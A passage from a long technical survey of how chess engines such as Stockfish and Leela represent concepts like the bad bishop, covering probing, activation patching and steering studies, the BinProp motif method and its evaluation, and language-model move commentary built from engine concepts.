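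Pálsson's thesis includes a study with Björnsson that compares the two directly. They trained several copies of Stockfish 15.1's network, each on data from which they had removed every position with a certain concept. Each copy then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, and they measured the concept's importance by how many Elo points the copy lost.

| Concept removed from the training data | Elo points lost |
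|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They then probed the regular network for the same six concepts. Probe accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a small neural network. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost the same probe accuracy, although losing the bishop pair concept lowered Elo by twice as many points.

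Pálsson and Björnsson call the correlation of 0.69 moderate, which may overstate it. With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. When they used the linear probe's accuracy to predict the importance of a concept left out of the fit, the average error was 9.6 Elo points. Always guessing the average importance of the other five concepts would give an average error of 10.2.

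The drop in probe accuracy between the regular network and the copy trained without the concept was a better predictor. For the neural probe, this drop had a correlation of 0.92 with importance and predicted it with an average error of 3.7 Elo points. However, measuring the drop requires retraining the engine's network for every concept, and the sample size is still six.

Low probe accuracy can also mislead. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress a board into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them, which it learned to do almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, while this became easier to detect from the rebuilt board.

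The retrained copies also provide some evidence about piece values. The copy trained without positions where only one side had the bishop pair gave a second bishop a lower value than the other copies did, and the copy trained without positions where only one side had a queen gave the queen a value about half a pawn lower. The researchers made up the dark-square concept expecting it to be irrelevant. Its definition doesn't involve the bishops, so its small effect doesn't mean that bad bishops are unimportant. The researchers also warn that removing positions can remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

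### Replacing activations and cutting links

In activation patching, which requires no retraining, researchers run a network on an original board and on an altered one, for example with one pawn removed. They then run the original board again, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the move probabilities change, the network was using information stored at that square that differs between the two boards.

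In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this method in 2024 to study whether Leela's policy network represents future moves. They took about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved without search but a weaker network did not. To avoid simple patterns that both networks could detect, they chose alterations that changed the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker one's output. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

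The important square was the one where the player's second move in the solution would land. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also switched off a single attention link that carries information from that square to the target square of the first move. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Switching off the other 4,095 links in the same head had a much smaller effect. Leela's network therefore uses information about future moves in at least some tactical positions.

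An intervention can also change the output simply because it gives later layers unfamiliar activations. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of another chess-playing model, compares six conditions. One replaces the original activations with an average of real ones. Others use random numbers of the same overall size, or zeros, which that model never encounters in normal use.

Altered boards also lack the game history that Leela normally receives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version of Leela that receives only the current position, which makes altered boards easier to use.

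### Safe moves in Leela's late layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, revised in 2026, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek turned from future moves to named concepts. They read move probabilities from every layer of the same Leela network by switching off what the later layers add and passing the result to the policy head. In some puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. In one mate in two, the winning queen capture had a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where a queen retreat ranked first.

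The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Patching squares and cutting the attention link had effects similar to those on solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller, so the look-ahead was still working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of the puzzles. This suggested that the late layers favour safe play.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues defined a layer's *concept preference* as the average change in a Stockfish 8 term over the moves the layer favours. If c(s) is the term's value in position s, $s_m$ is the position after move m, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move at layer ℓ, then

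$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[\,c(s_m)-c(s)\,]$$

In position A, with Black to move, moving the bishop from c8 to a6 raises Stockfish 12's mobility value by 41 units. If a layer gives this move a probability of 30% and gives 70% to king moves, which don't change the bishop's mobility, the layer's preference for bishop mobility is 0.3 × 41 = 12.3 units. This number measures only which moves the layer favours, so a layer can have this preference without representing mobility.

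On average over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. In the late layers, the preference fell for these moves and rose for moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then pushed the network against this shift. They calculated which change in a layer's activations would most increase the final output's preference for a concept, and averaged this direction over many positions and all 64 squares. Steering adds it to every square:

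$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the layer's activations, and α is the strength. A negative α reduces the preference. The best setting reduced the weight on opponent threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, which is a large change, equal to half the average length of the layer's activations.

| Puzzles | Result |
|---|---|
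| General set, solved without steering | 88.6% |
| General set, solved with steering | 92.4% |
| Gained and lost, out of 10,000 | 519 gained, 129 lost |
| Forgotten puzzles in the general set | 62.4% recovered |
| Separate set of forgotten puzzles | 71.7% recovered |
| Puzzles that no layer had solved | 34.4% solved |

The researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, repeating this for 200 random splits, so the 92.4% does not come from choosing the best setting after the fact. They also did not use the separate set of forgotten puzzles to choose the strength. As a control, they steered along 50 random directions, choosing the strength in the same way. Three of the four safety-related concepts clearly beat this control at every layer. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers.

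Steering may work simply by making the network favour captures, checks and sacrifices, and a comparison with random directions does not rule this out. Such moves begin 98.3% of the forgotten solutions. Stockfish terms that separated these moves from others tended to steer better, but the correlation was only 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Steering on threats or the opponent's king also worked better than this relationship predicted. The explanation is therefore incomplete, although a reluctance to sacrifice is part of what the researchers mean by safe play.

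Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Removing a late preference that hid a solution should have little effect on these puzzles, because no solution had appeared in any layer. Steering must therefore also promote good attacking moves that no layer had ranked first.

The 129 losses show that preferring safety is sometimes correct even in puzzles, which reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do. In a tournament without search, the network's rating rose from 1670 after layer 13 to 2268 after the final layer, so the final layer helps much more often than it hurts.

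Sandmann and colleagues tested steering on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in others. They acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network computes, and that their measure covers only the change from a single move. They do not explain how the network produces its preference for safety.

All these results concern the network's top move, which may differ from the engine's. In the search that produces Leela's training data, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. An intervention can therefore change the policy head's top move without changing the move the full engine would play after a long search.

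### Where the steering direction comes from

Sandmann and colleagues derived their direction from the network's output, so a small step along it necessarily changes the network's preference for moves that limit the opponent's threats. The informative result is that this change restores correct moves, but that doesn't establish that layer 13 contains a number for "opponent threats".

A direction taken from the activations alone has the opposite weakness, because it may describe a concept without affecting the choice. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, demonstrate this with a small network that can reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. One common method subtracts the average activations on one route from those on the other. At the fork, however, both routes start from the same position and have the same activations h, so the difference is

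$$h^+ - h^- = h - h = 0$$

Any difference that remains comes from positions after the decision. Steering the network along this difference only changed how often it took the upper route from 43% to 41%. Steering along a direction calculated from the move probabilities raised the rate to 82%.

The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero could have the same problem, because they come from comparing positions along chosen and rejected lines. In position A, such a comparison might yield a direction for "white knight on c5". Adding that direction could make the network evaluate the position as if the knight were already on c5, without making the knight's first move, to c3, more likely.

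Poupart and colleagues also calculated directions for forks, pins and skewers in a Maia network, which imitates human players. They used 40 puzzles for each theme and rewarded the network for choosing the solution. On new puzzles, each direction multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 for its own theme, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2.

They conclude that the themes are compatible and reinforce each other. But if adding the pin and skewer directions also improves play on forks, the directions may all favour forcing moves in general. Using all three also changes the network more than using one. Testing the pin direction alone on fork puzzles would help show how specific it is.

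### A test for the bad bishop

No published study appears to have intervened on a network's representation of how pawn structure changes a piece's value. The closest experiments each lack part of the test:

- Sandmann and colleagues steered along all of Stockfish 8's usable terms, including "pawns" and "bishops". The second contains the penalty for pawns on the bishop's colour. They measured only how many puzzles the network solved, and treated the two terms separately.
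- *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* compares removing a pawn on g2 with switching off a feature that represents it. Both changed the move probabilities in a similar way, and switching off the feature also weakened a later feature for exchanging queens. This is an interaction between a pawn and a piece, but a tactical one, because the pawn was protecting the queen.
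- *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer Maia-2. It checks how well their features match 93 labelled chess concepts, but it averages the activations before extracting features, so it can't isolate what the network stores about one bishop.

For Leela, a direct test could use position A and the variant with Black's pawns on f7, g6 and h7, where the bishop is free. Black's bishop stands on c8 on both boards, so the activations for c8 can differ only because of information from other squares. We would run A with the c8 activations from the variant and measure the change in Black's expected result. We would then repeat this with a black knight on c8 on both boards. The effect specific to the bishop is

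$$E = \bigl(V_{\text{patched}} - V_{\text{original}}\bigr)_{\text{bishop}} - \bigl(V_{\text{patched}} - V_{\text{original}}\bigr)_{\text{knight}}$$

If the patch raised Black's expected result by 0.06 with the bishop and by 0.01 with the knight, E would be 0.05. To see whether the concept affects the choice of move, we would check whether the patch makes Black less likely to move the bishop to a6, or White less likely to start moving its knight toward c5. The test would need thousands of such pairs, and controls that patch c8 from boards where the pawns have moved but the bishop is still bad.

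Stockfish's NNUE has no separate activations for each square, but the pair inputs in version 18 allow a narrower change. In position A, a program could switch off the input that pairs the bishop on c8 with the pawn on e6, leave each piece's own input on, and compare the static scores before and after.

A researcher could test whether the concept of a bad bishop, one blocked by its own pawns, affects the engine's choice by setting the weights of all inputs that pair a bishop with its own pawns to zero, running the usual search on many positions, and counting how often the best move changes. However, no legal board produces this combination of inputs, so some of the effect might come from giving the network unfamiliar input. The network could also still detect some bad bishops from the ordinary piece inputs.

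### One pawn move changes many concepts

In position A, Black can advance the f-pawn by one or two squares. The table uses Stockfish 12's endgame penalty for pawns that restrict a bishop.

| | Position A | Pawn to f6 | Pawn to f5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pawns on light squares | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Black's blocked central pawns | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Penalty on the bishop | −63 | −42 | −84 |
| Another pawn protects e6 | Yes | No | No |
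| A black pawn attacks e5 | No | Yes | No |

Moving the pawn to f6 reduces the bishop's penalty, but it also weakens e6, attacks White's pawn on e5 and lets White capture with check. If patching in activations from the resulting position changes the network's preferred move, any of these could be the reason. Moving the pawn to f5 also stops it protecting e6 but increases the penalty, so comparing the two moves separates some of the effects, but not all of them, because only the move to f6 attacks e5.

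Steering has a similar problem when concepts overlap in the activations. Suppose a and b are directions of length 1 whose weighted sums measure two concepts. Adding αa to the activations changes the measurement of the second concept by

$$b\cdot(h+\alpha a) - b\cdot h = \alpha\,(a\cdot b)$$

If a · b is 0.6, a push of 0.5 along a also shifts the second concept by 0.3. Researchers can remove the overlap by subtracting the part of a that points along b. This makes sense for two unrelated concepts that happen to occur together, but blocked pawns are part of what makes a bishop bad, so subtracting their direction would remove part of the concept under test. The comparison with a knight avoids this because it keeps the blocked pawns and removes only the effects they have on both pieces.

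An intervention can also fail because the network has a second route for the same information. Sandmann and colleagues found this when they cut the attention link for future moves in a subset of forgotten puzzles where the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the link displaced that move in 29.9% of cases, and cutting the corresponding link in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. If patching c8 had no effect in position A, the network might not use information about how the pawns restrict the bishop, or it might also store that information on d5 and e6.

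## Explaining why one move is preferred to another

Interventions can show that a concept affects an engine's choice, but a player who asks about a move usually has a particular alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, calls the answer to such a question contrastive. The question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected.

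Whether an answer is good depends on the foil, the alternative the question has in view. In the paper's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for both.

The same thing happens in position A, the endgame in which Black's own pawns shut in the bishop on c8. White's knight can reach c5 in three moves, either through c3 and a4 or through c1 and b3. "Black's bishop is bad" might explain why White moves the knight rather than the king, but it can't explain why White starts with c3 rather than c1, because the bishop is equally bad either way.

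Press and Golubev ask what becomes true after one move but not after the other. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes such questions, where the alternative is hypothetical, from questions about two situations that both occurred. "Why is the bishop worth less in A than in B?" is of the second kind, so the methods for answering it do not directly explain why one move in A is preferred to another.

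### Comparing evaluation terms at the ends of lines

Sadikov, Možina and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Chess Tutor*, built a program that comments on moves by using the handwritten evaluation of the engine Crafty. It works in four steps:

1. Crafty searches from the move in question and returns the principal variation.
2. The program records the value of every evaluation term in the starting position and at the end of the line. Both positions have to be quiet, so that neither falls in the middle of an exchange.
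3. It subtracts the first list of values from the second.
4. About 25 rules, written by chess experts, turn the differences into comments. They drop changes that cancel out and merge related ones.

One example is from a 1994 game between Kasparov and Shirov. Shirov, playing Black, moved a knight to c5, which Crafty scored at +0.43 for White. Crafty preferred a rook move to a7, with a score of −0.01. The table shows how the terms change, in centipawns, over the 11-half-move line starting with the rook move. Negative changes favour Black.

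| Crafty's term | Change | Used in the final comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of pieces to the enemy king | −51 | No |
| Pawn structure | −27 | Yes |
| White's knight outposts | −15 | Yes |
| White's back rank | −12 | No |
| Centralization of White's knights | −6 | Yes |
| Mobility of Black's bishops | +6 | No |
| Placement of White's bishops | +10 | Yes |
| Mobility of White's bishops | +12 | Yes |
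| Black's bishop and the pawns on its colour | +12 | No |
| Black's back rank | +12 | No |
| Black's bishop pair | +20 | Yes |
| Total | −39 | −6 for the terms used |

The final comment is that Black has improved the pawn structure and the activity of the pieces, and that White has lost a strong knight. In return, Black has given up the bishop pair and White's bishop has improved. A chess teacher might say the same, but the terms behind these remarks add up to only 6 of the 39 centipawns that Black gains. The comment omits the largest change, which is in how close the pieces are to the enemy king, because a rule suppresses it below a threshold of 60. The remark about activity doesn't come from Crafty's score. According to Guid, it relies on two features that the researchers added.

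Even with a handwritten evaluation, whose terms fully determine the static score, a readable comment can leave out much of what produced that score.

The table also answers a slightly different question from the one a player would ask. It compares the end of the line with the position before the rook move, not with what happens after the knight move. If t is the list of term values, comparing the two moves gives

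$$[t(\text{end}_1)-t(\text{start})]-[t(\text{end}_2)-t(\text{start})]=t(\text{end}_1)-t(\text{end}_2)$$

The starting position cancels out, as does every change that happens in both lines. For example, if both sides castle whichever move Black chooses, castling does not appear in the explanation. Sadikov and colleagues planned to compare a move with the best available one in this way, but described that part of the program as highly experimental.

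In position A, moving Black's bishop from c8 to a6 improves its mobility term in Stockfish 12's handwritten evaluation but leaves the penalty for its pawns unchanged. If the final positions of two lines differ only in this way, comparing them would produce the comment that the bishop has become more mobile, without mentioning the pawns that made the move worth playing.

If Black instead exchanges the bishop for White's knight, the penalty disappears, which taken literally would mean the bishop has improved. Sadikov and colleagues had this problem with a similar term in Crafty, so they wrote a rule that reports the exchange of a bad bishop.

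### DecodeChess and the trouble with a single line

DecodeChess, a commercial website, explains Stockfish's recommended moves to ordinary players. DecodeChess' *Answering Frequently Asked Questions* lists threats, plans, concepts, good moves and the functions of individual pieces as the parts of an explanation. The service uses Stockfish 12 with its neural network, usually at a depth of around 24. According to DecodeChess' *Watch a product tour*, users can also make a simple contrast by switching between the opponent's threats before and after the recommended move.

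The algorithm is proprietary. In 2023, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* noted that its techniques were unpublished and called its explanations somewhat rudimentary. A user can verify a claim that a bishop is restricted by looking at the board, but cannot tell whether the claim came from Stockfish's evaluation, its search, or a separate list of patterns.

A published method that relies on one line for each move can still mislead. A line can end after the important feature has disappeared, like the strong knight in Guid's example that Black later exchanges. Lines also have no natural stopping point. Guid says the right length depends partly on the reader's playing strength, and suggests using shallower searches to find shorter lines.

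Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, follow seven quantities, such as mobility and pressure, through a whole game instead of relying on the last position. They recognize a strategy when these values stay within a certain range for several moves and approach the centre of that range. Their method could detect a strong knight even if it is later captured. So far they have illustrated the method on only two annotated games, and it doesn't compare a move with an alternative.

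Single lines are also a problem because any two end positions differ in many irrelevant ways. Suppose a yes/no fact has nothing to do with who is better and is true on half of all boards. The probability that it is true at the end of the better line and false at the end of the worse one is 1/4, so about 250 out of 1,000 such facts would look like explanations. With four independent boards for each move, the probability that the fact is true on all four boards for the better move and false on all four for the worse one is 1/256, and only about four facts would remain. Boards from the same continuation aren't independent, though, because they often share most of their pawn structure.

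### How BinProp finds and ranks motifs

Press and Golubev compare many positions instead of two. Starting from the position in question, Stockfish 18 plays out both the better move and the alternative, first to a quiet position and then along several plausible branches. The positives are positions in which the better move's advantage survives, and the negatives are positions that follow the alternative.

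Press and Golubev's program, BinProp, explains the difference with motifs, which are yes/no rules about a board written as short Python functions. It chooses them from a library that a language model built beforehand. The library depends on 200,000 positions from strong players' games on Lichess, which Stockfish scored at depth 12. In half of these positions, called the winning set W, the side to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.50 pawns, and in the rest, called the losing set L, it is behind by the same amount.

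The language model proposes one motif f at a time, and the program measures how much more often it is true in winning positions:

$$\Delta(f)=P(f\mid W)-P(f\mid L)$$

"The side to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. A motif needs a Δ of more than one point to enter the library.

It also must not overlap too much with an existing motif g. The overlap is the share of winning positions satisfying f that also satisfy g:

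$$C(f,g)=P(g\mid f,\,W)$$

If this exceeds 70% for any existing motif, the program rejects f, unless f has a higher Δ than all the motifs it overlaps with. In that case, f replaces them. The language model then receives the result, often with boards on which its motif failed, and proposes another motif. The loop runs 100 times.

Whether the overlap rule rejects a motif depends on the order of the proposals. In one example, a motif about extra pieces is true in 10,870 winning positions, and material advantage is also true in all of them, so the overlap is 100% and the program rejects the narrower motif. If the narrower motif had come first, material advantage would have overlapped with it in only 10,870 of 61,523 positions, or 18%, and the program would have kept both. A specific idea such as a bad bishop can be missing just because the model found a broader one earlier.

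To explain a particular move, BinProp runs every motif in the library on the positives and negatives. A motif's fit is the lower of two numbers, the share of positives on which it is true and the share of negatives on which it is false. The program ranks motifs by

$$\Delta(f)\times\text{fit}(f)$$

and returns the best few. A language model finally puts them into words.

### Testing explanations on nearby mistakes

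The evaluation uses 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move keeps an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, and the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. Press and Golubev give the explaining model four positive and four negative examples for each position. They then test the motifs on eight more positives, eight more negatives and eight nearby negatives, none of which the model was given.

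A nearby negative starts with the better move and follows a good continuation almost to the end. Then the player with the advantage makes a weaker move and loses it. The last two half-moves contain no capture or promotion, so the board still looks much like a positive. If $a_+$, $a_-$ and $a_{\text{near}}$ are a motif's accuracies on the three groups, its score is

$$\min(a_+,\ a_-,\ a_{\text{near}})$$

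The score is the lowest of the three results, so a statement that fails on one group scores low even if it succeeds on the other two. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" can be true on every positive and false on every ordinary negative, and still score zero if it is true on every nearby negative.

With direct prompting, the language model saw the same eight boards and proposed three motifs on the spot. BinProp chose up to three motifs from the library made by the same model. The intervals are for the gain, in percentage points.

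| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 22.0 to 31.1 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 21.0 to 27.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 13.2 to 20.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 14.7 to 21.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 8.9 to 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | −0.4 to 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 10.5 to 18.4 |
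| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 4.0 to 10.3 |

Direct prompting often produced motifs that described incidental features of a position. One of Fable 5's motifs required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, and one of Opus 5's required only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both scored zero. BinProp did clearly better for seven of the eight models, although it had the advantage of feedback from 200,000 scored positions.

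It is less clear which parts of BinProp help. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 built better libraries when they proposed motifs without feedback, but GLM-5.2 did much worse that way. Each of these results comes from a single run. The check against the eight example boards is clearly important. When the program ranked Qwen3.5's motifs by Δ alone, dropping this check reduced the score from 0.178 to 0.016. Choosing randomly among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking for all four models tested.

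The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Consider a meaningless rule that in effect tosses a coin for each board. Its number of correct answers in a group of eight, X, averages four, and its average score is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}P(X\ge k)^3\approx 0.35$$

Every average in the table is lower than this. BinProp would reject such a rule because its Δ would be close to zero, but the comparison shows that 0.296 doesn't mean 30% of the explanations are right. Real chess features can do worse than coin tosses because they tend to persist from one move to the next, so a motif that is true on the positives is often true on the nearby negatives too.

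This is a serious problem for pawn structure. Suppose the better move locks the pawns and leaves the opponent with a bad bishop, while the alternative lets the bishop out. "The opponent has a bad bishop" is then true in all the positives and false in all the negatives. In the nearby negatives, one careless move has lost the advantage, but the bishop is usually still bad. If it is bad in all of them, the accuracies on the three sets are 1, 1 and 0, so the score is 0, even though the motif explains why the move is better. The nearby negatives filter out accidental facts, but they also penalize lasting features that make an advantage possible without guaranteeing it.

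Press and Golubev found that higher-scoring motifs are more useful for choosing moves. They fitted formulas, each a weighted sum of ten motifs, to Stockfish's scores and checked how often each formula preferred the continuation of Stockfish's best move. This rate had a correlation of 0.66 with the average score of the formula's motifs. However, the two measures overlap, since both are higher for motifs that separate good continuations from worse ones.

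### The bad minor piece in positions A and B

Opus 5's library contains a motif called "Opponent saddled with a bad minor piece", with a Δ of 8.0 points. Its description requires roughly equal material, healthy knights and bishops for the side to move, and at least one poor knight or bishop for the opponent. A piece can be poor because it has almost no safe squares, is still on its home rank, is stuck at the edge of the board, or is a bishop shut in behind blocked pawns of its own colour.

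White is to move in both A and B. Material is equal and White's knight has four safe squares in each, so the result depends on Black's bishop. The last column shows the variant of A in which Black's pawns do not block the bishop.

| | A | B | A with Black's pawns on f7, g6 and h7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe squares for the bishop | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Bishop on its home rank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black pawns on light squares | 3 | 0 | 3 |
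| Of these, blocked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A player would call the bishop bad | Yes | No | No |

The condition about blocked pawns matches a player's judgement on all three boards, but the description presents the conditions as alternatives. If being on the home rank is enough by itself, the motif is true on all three boards and can't explain any difference between them. Three safe squares might also count as "almost no safe squares", which would make the motif true in both A and B. To explain a move, we therefore need to know which condition made the motif true, as well as the motif's name. BinProp records this for the explanations it displays.

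The Δ of 8.0 combines four kinds of poor piece, includes knights, and depends on the other side's pieces being healthy, so it doesn't measure the effect of a bad bishop either.

Even when the bad minor piece motif is true for the right reason, the ranking can leave it out of the top three. With a perfect fit, its rank value is 8.0. Three broader motifs in the same library, for material, general positional advantages and permanently weak squares, have Δ values of 48.4, 34.8 and 18.8. If each fits only half of the boards, their rank values are 24.2, 17.4 and 9.4, all higher than 8.0.

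A motif in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's library has a worse defect. By its description, it is true when the side to move has a bishop and its own pawns on central squares of the bishop's colour, while the opponent has no such restriction. With Black to move, this is true in A, because of the pawn on d5, and false in B. The motif separates the positions as a player would, but BinProp counts it in Black's favour. It entered the library because it is more common in winning positions. A likely reason is that it requires central pawns, which are usually an asset. A student who took it as advice would put pawns on squares where they restrict the bishop.

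### What fifteen chess masters preferred

Press and Golubev also showed explanations to 15 titled players. Each question had two positions and two explanations of why one position was better, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting of the same language model. The players didn't know which was which. They favoured BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of their 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the study doesn't establish that titled players prefer BinProp's explanations.

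If the 232 choices were independent, the interval would be about 54% to 66%. The published interval is wider and more realistic because each master answered several questions and different masters judged some of the same explanations.

On questions where all the masters agreed, the preference for BinProp was 74.6%, with a wide interval of 48.4% to 94.7%. Selecting unanimous questions also exaggerates any preference. Suppose each master independently has a 60% chance of choosing BinProp on every question. Two masters both choose it with a probability of 0.36 and both reject it with a probability of 0.16, so it wins 69% of the unanimous questions. With three masters, it wins 77%. The higher preference on unanimous questions therefore doesn't show that BinProp is better on the questions with the clearest answers.

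The evidence that masters prefer higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger. They chose the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (interval 49.8% to 71.5%), and 13 of the 15 masters chose it more often than not. Two masters who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, so any automatic score could match their choices only loosely.

### Is a feature that generalizes enough?

Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't test faithfulness. BinProp couldn't test it anyway, because it receives only positions, lines of play and scores. Two engines could produce identical lines and scores even if one has a term for bad bishops and the other has no such concept but searches far enough to see that Black will lose a pawn. BinProp would receive the same input from both, so it couldn't identify which engine had used the concept.

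*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), which maps research on chess reasoning, lists an explanation's usefulness and its faithfulness as separate things to evaluate. A learner mainly needs the explanation to be useful. If Black's bishop is bad and that is why the knight belongs on c5, a student benefits from hearing it, however the engine found the move.

Generalization alone doesn't guarantee this, as the DeepSeek motif shows. The feature has to contribute to the advantage, not merely accompany it, and the student has to be able to recognize it during a game. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, and some list more conditions than most people could check at the board. Opus 5 scored nearly as well with 20 of its 30 motifs built around a single idea, so a high score doesn't require that much complexity.

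The study with masters measured which explanation they preferred, not whether anyone played better afterwards. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) describes a design better suited to measuring improvement. Participants played chess on three consecutive days in one of four groups. One group had no help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The other two saw the highlighted move with written reasons, based either on Stockfish's evaluation alone or on that evaluation plus facts about captures, checks and checkmate. Comparing these two groups with the group that saw only the move separates the value of an explanation from the value of being shown a good move. A test of BinProp could make the same comparison, then have participants play new positions without help.

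An auditor wants to know what determines the engine's choices, perhaps to predict where it will go wrong. A feature that generalizes is only a hypothesis about what determines them. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the philosopher Lipton requires a contrastive explanation to identify a causal difference between what happened and the foil, the alternative that didn't happen. BinProp finds differences but doesn't test whether they cause the engine's preference.

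An auditor can test whether a feature explains a preference by changing the feature on the board and checking whether the preference changes. Let G be the engine's score for moving the knight to c3 minus its score for a king move. Suppose G is 0.40 pawns in position A and 0.10 in a variant where Black's pawns no longer restrict the bishop. The 0.30 drop would suggest that the preference depends partly on those pawns. But White also has a passed pawn in the variant, which could account for some of the drop, so the auditor would need many such pairs of positions.

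Even a consistent result would not show whether the concept is in the network or only emerges from search. The two imaginary engines would pass this test equally well, but in a position where the pawn is captured beyond the second engine's search depth, the first would avoid shutting in its own bishop and the second might not.

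## Turning engine knowledge into written explanations

BinProp uses a language model to propose rules, a program to test them, and a language model again to word the result. A much simpler method is to give a language model the board and a move and ask for an explanation. The text usually reads well, but the chess in it is often wrong. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five experienced players to rate comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, comments by GPT-4o, a general language model, averaged 0.36 for correctness, while comments on the same moves by members of an online chess forum averaged 0.62.

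To supply the chess knowledge that language models lack, researchers have given them an engine's best lines, its activations, and the concepts that probes detect in those activations.

### Naming the concepts that a move affects

Kim and colleagues used 21 concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as material, pawns and Black's bishops. Their method has four steps:

1. Stockfish 8 scores 200,000 positions on each concept. The researchers keep the highest and lowest 5%, or 10,000 positions of each kind.
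2. For each concept j, they train a linear probe to separate the two groups, using the last layer that Leela's heads share. The probe's weights $w_j$ give the concept a direction in the activations.
3. For a given move, they calculate how much each concept changes, $\Delta_j = w_j\cdot(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$, where z stands for the activations.
4. GPT-4o receives the concepts that the move affects most, the engine's evaluation, and a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces. It then writes the comment.

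| | Forum members | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Rate of illegal moves or non-existent pieces | | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Rate of tactical errors | | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Rate of errors about long-term advantages | | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

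When given the concepts, GPT-4o wrote comments that were about as correct as the forum's, and the players found them more relevant and complete. The gain came from fewer illegal moves and tactical errors. Errors about long-term advantages, which matter most for explaining pawn structure, were still as common as without any engine.

One reason may be that the probes make errors. They classified 91% of test positions correctly on average, but only 84% for pawns and 75% for Black's bishops, where guessing would give 50%. The test positions also came from the two extremes, so the probes probably do worse on ordinary positions.

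Ranking concepts by how much they change also hides lasting features, as Poupart's contrasts between lines do. In position A, the endgame in which Black's own pawns shut in the bishop on c8, White's knight moves to c3 largely because that bishop is bad. But the move doesn't change the bishop or its pawns, so an accurate probe's output would stay the same and the concept would rank low.

The comments are also only loosely tied to Leela's choice, because Kim and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test whether the heads use the probes' directions. GPT-4o can leave out a listed concept or add an unlisted reason. When Press and Golubev tested whether the ideas in such comments remain valid on new boards, the method scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for direct prompting and 0.296 for BinProp.

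### Describing the engine's best lines

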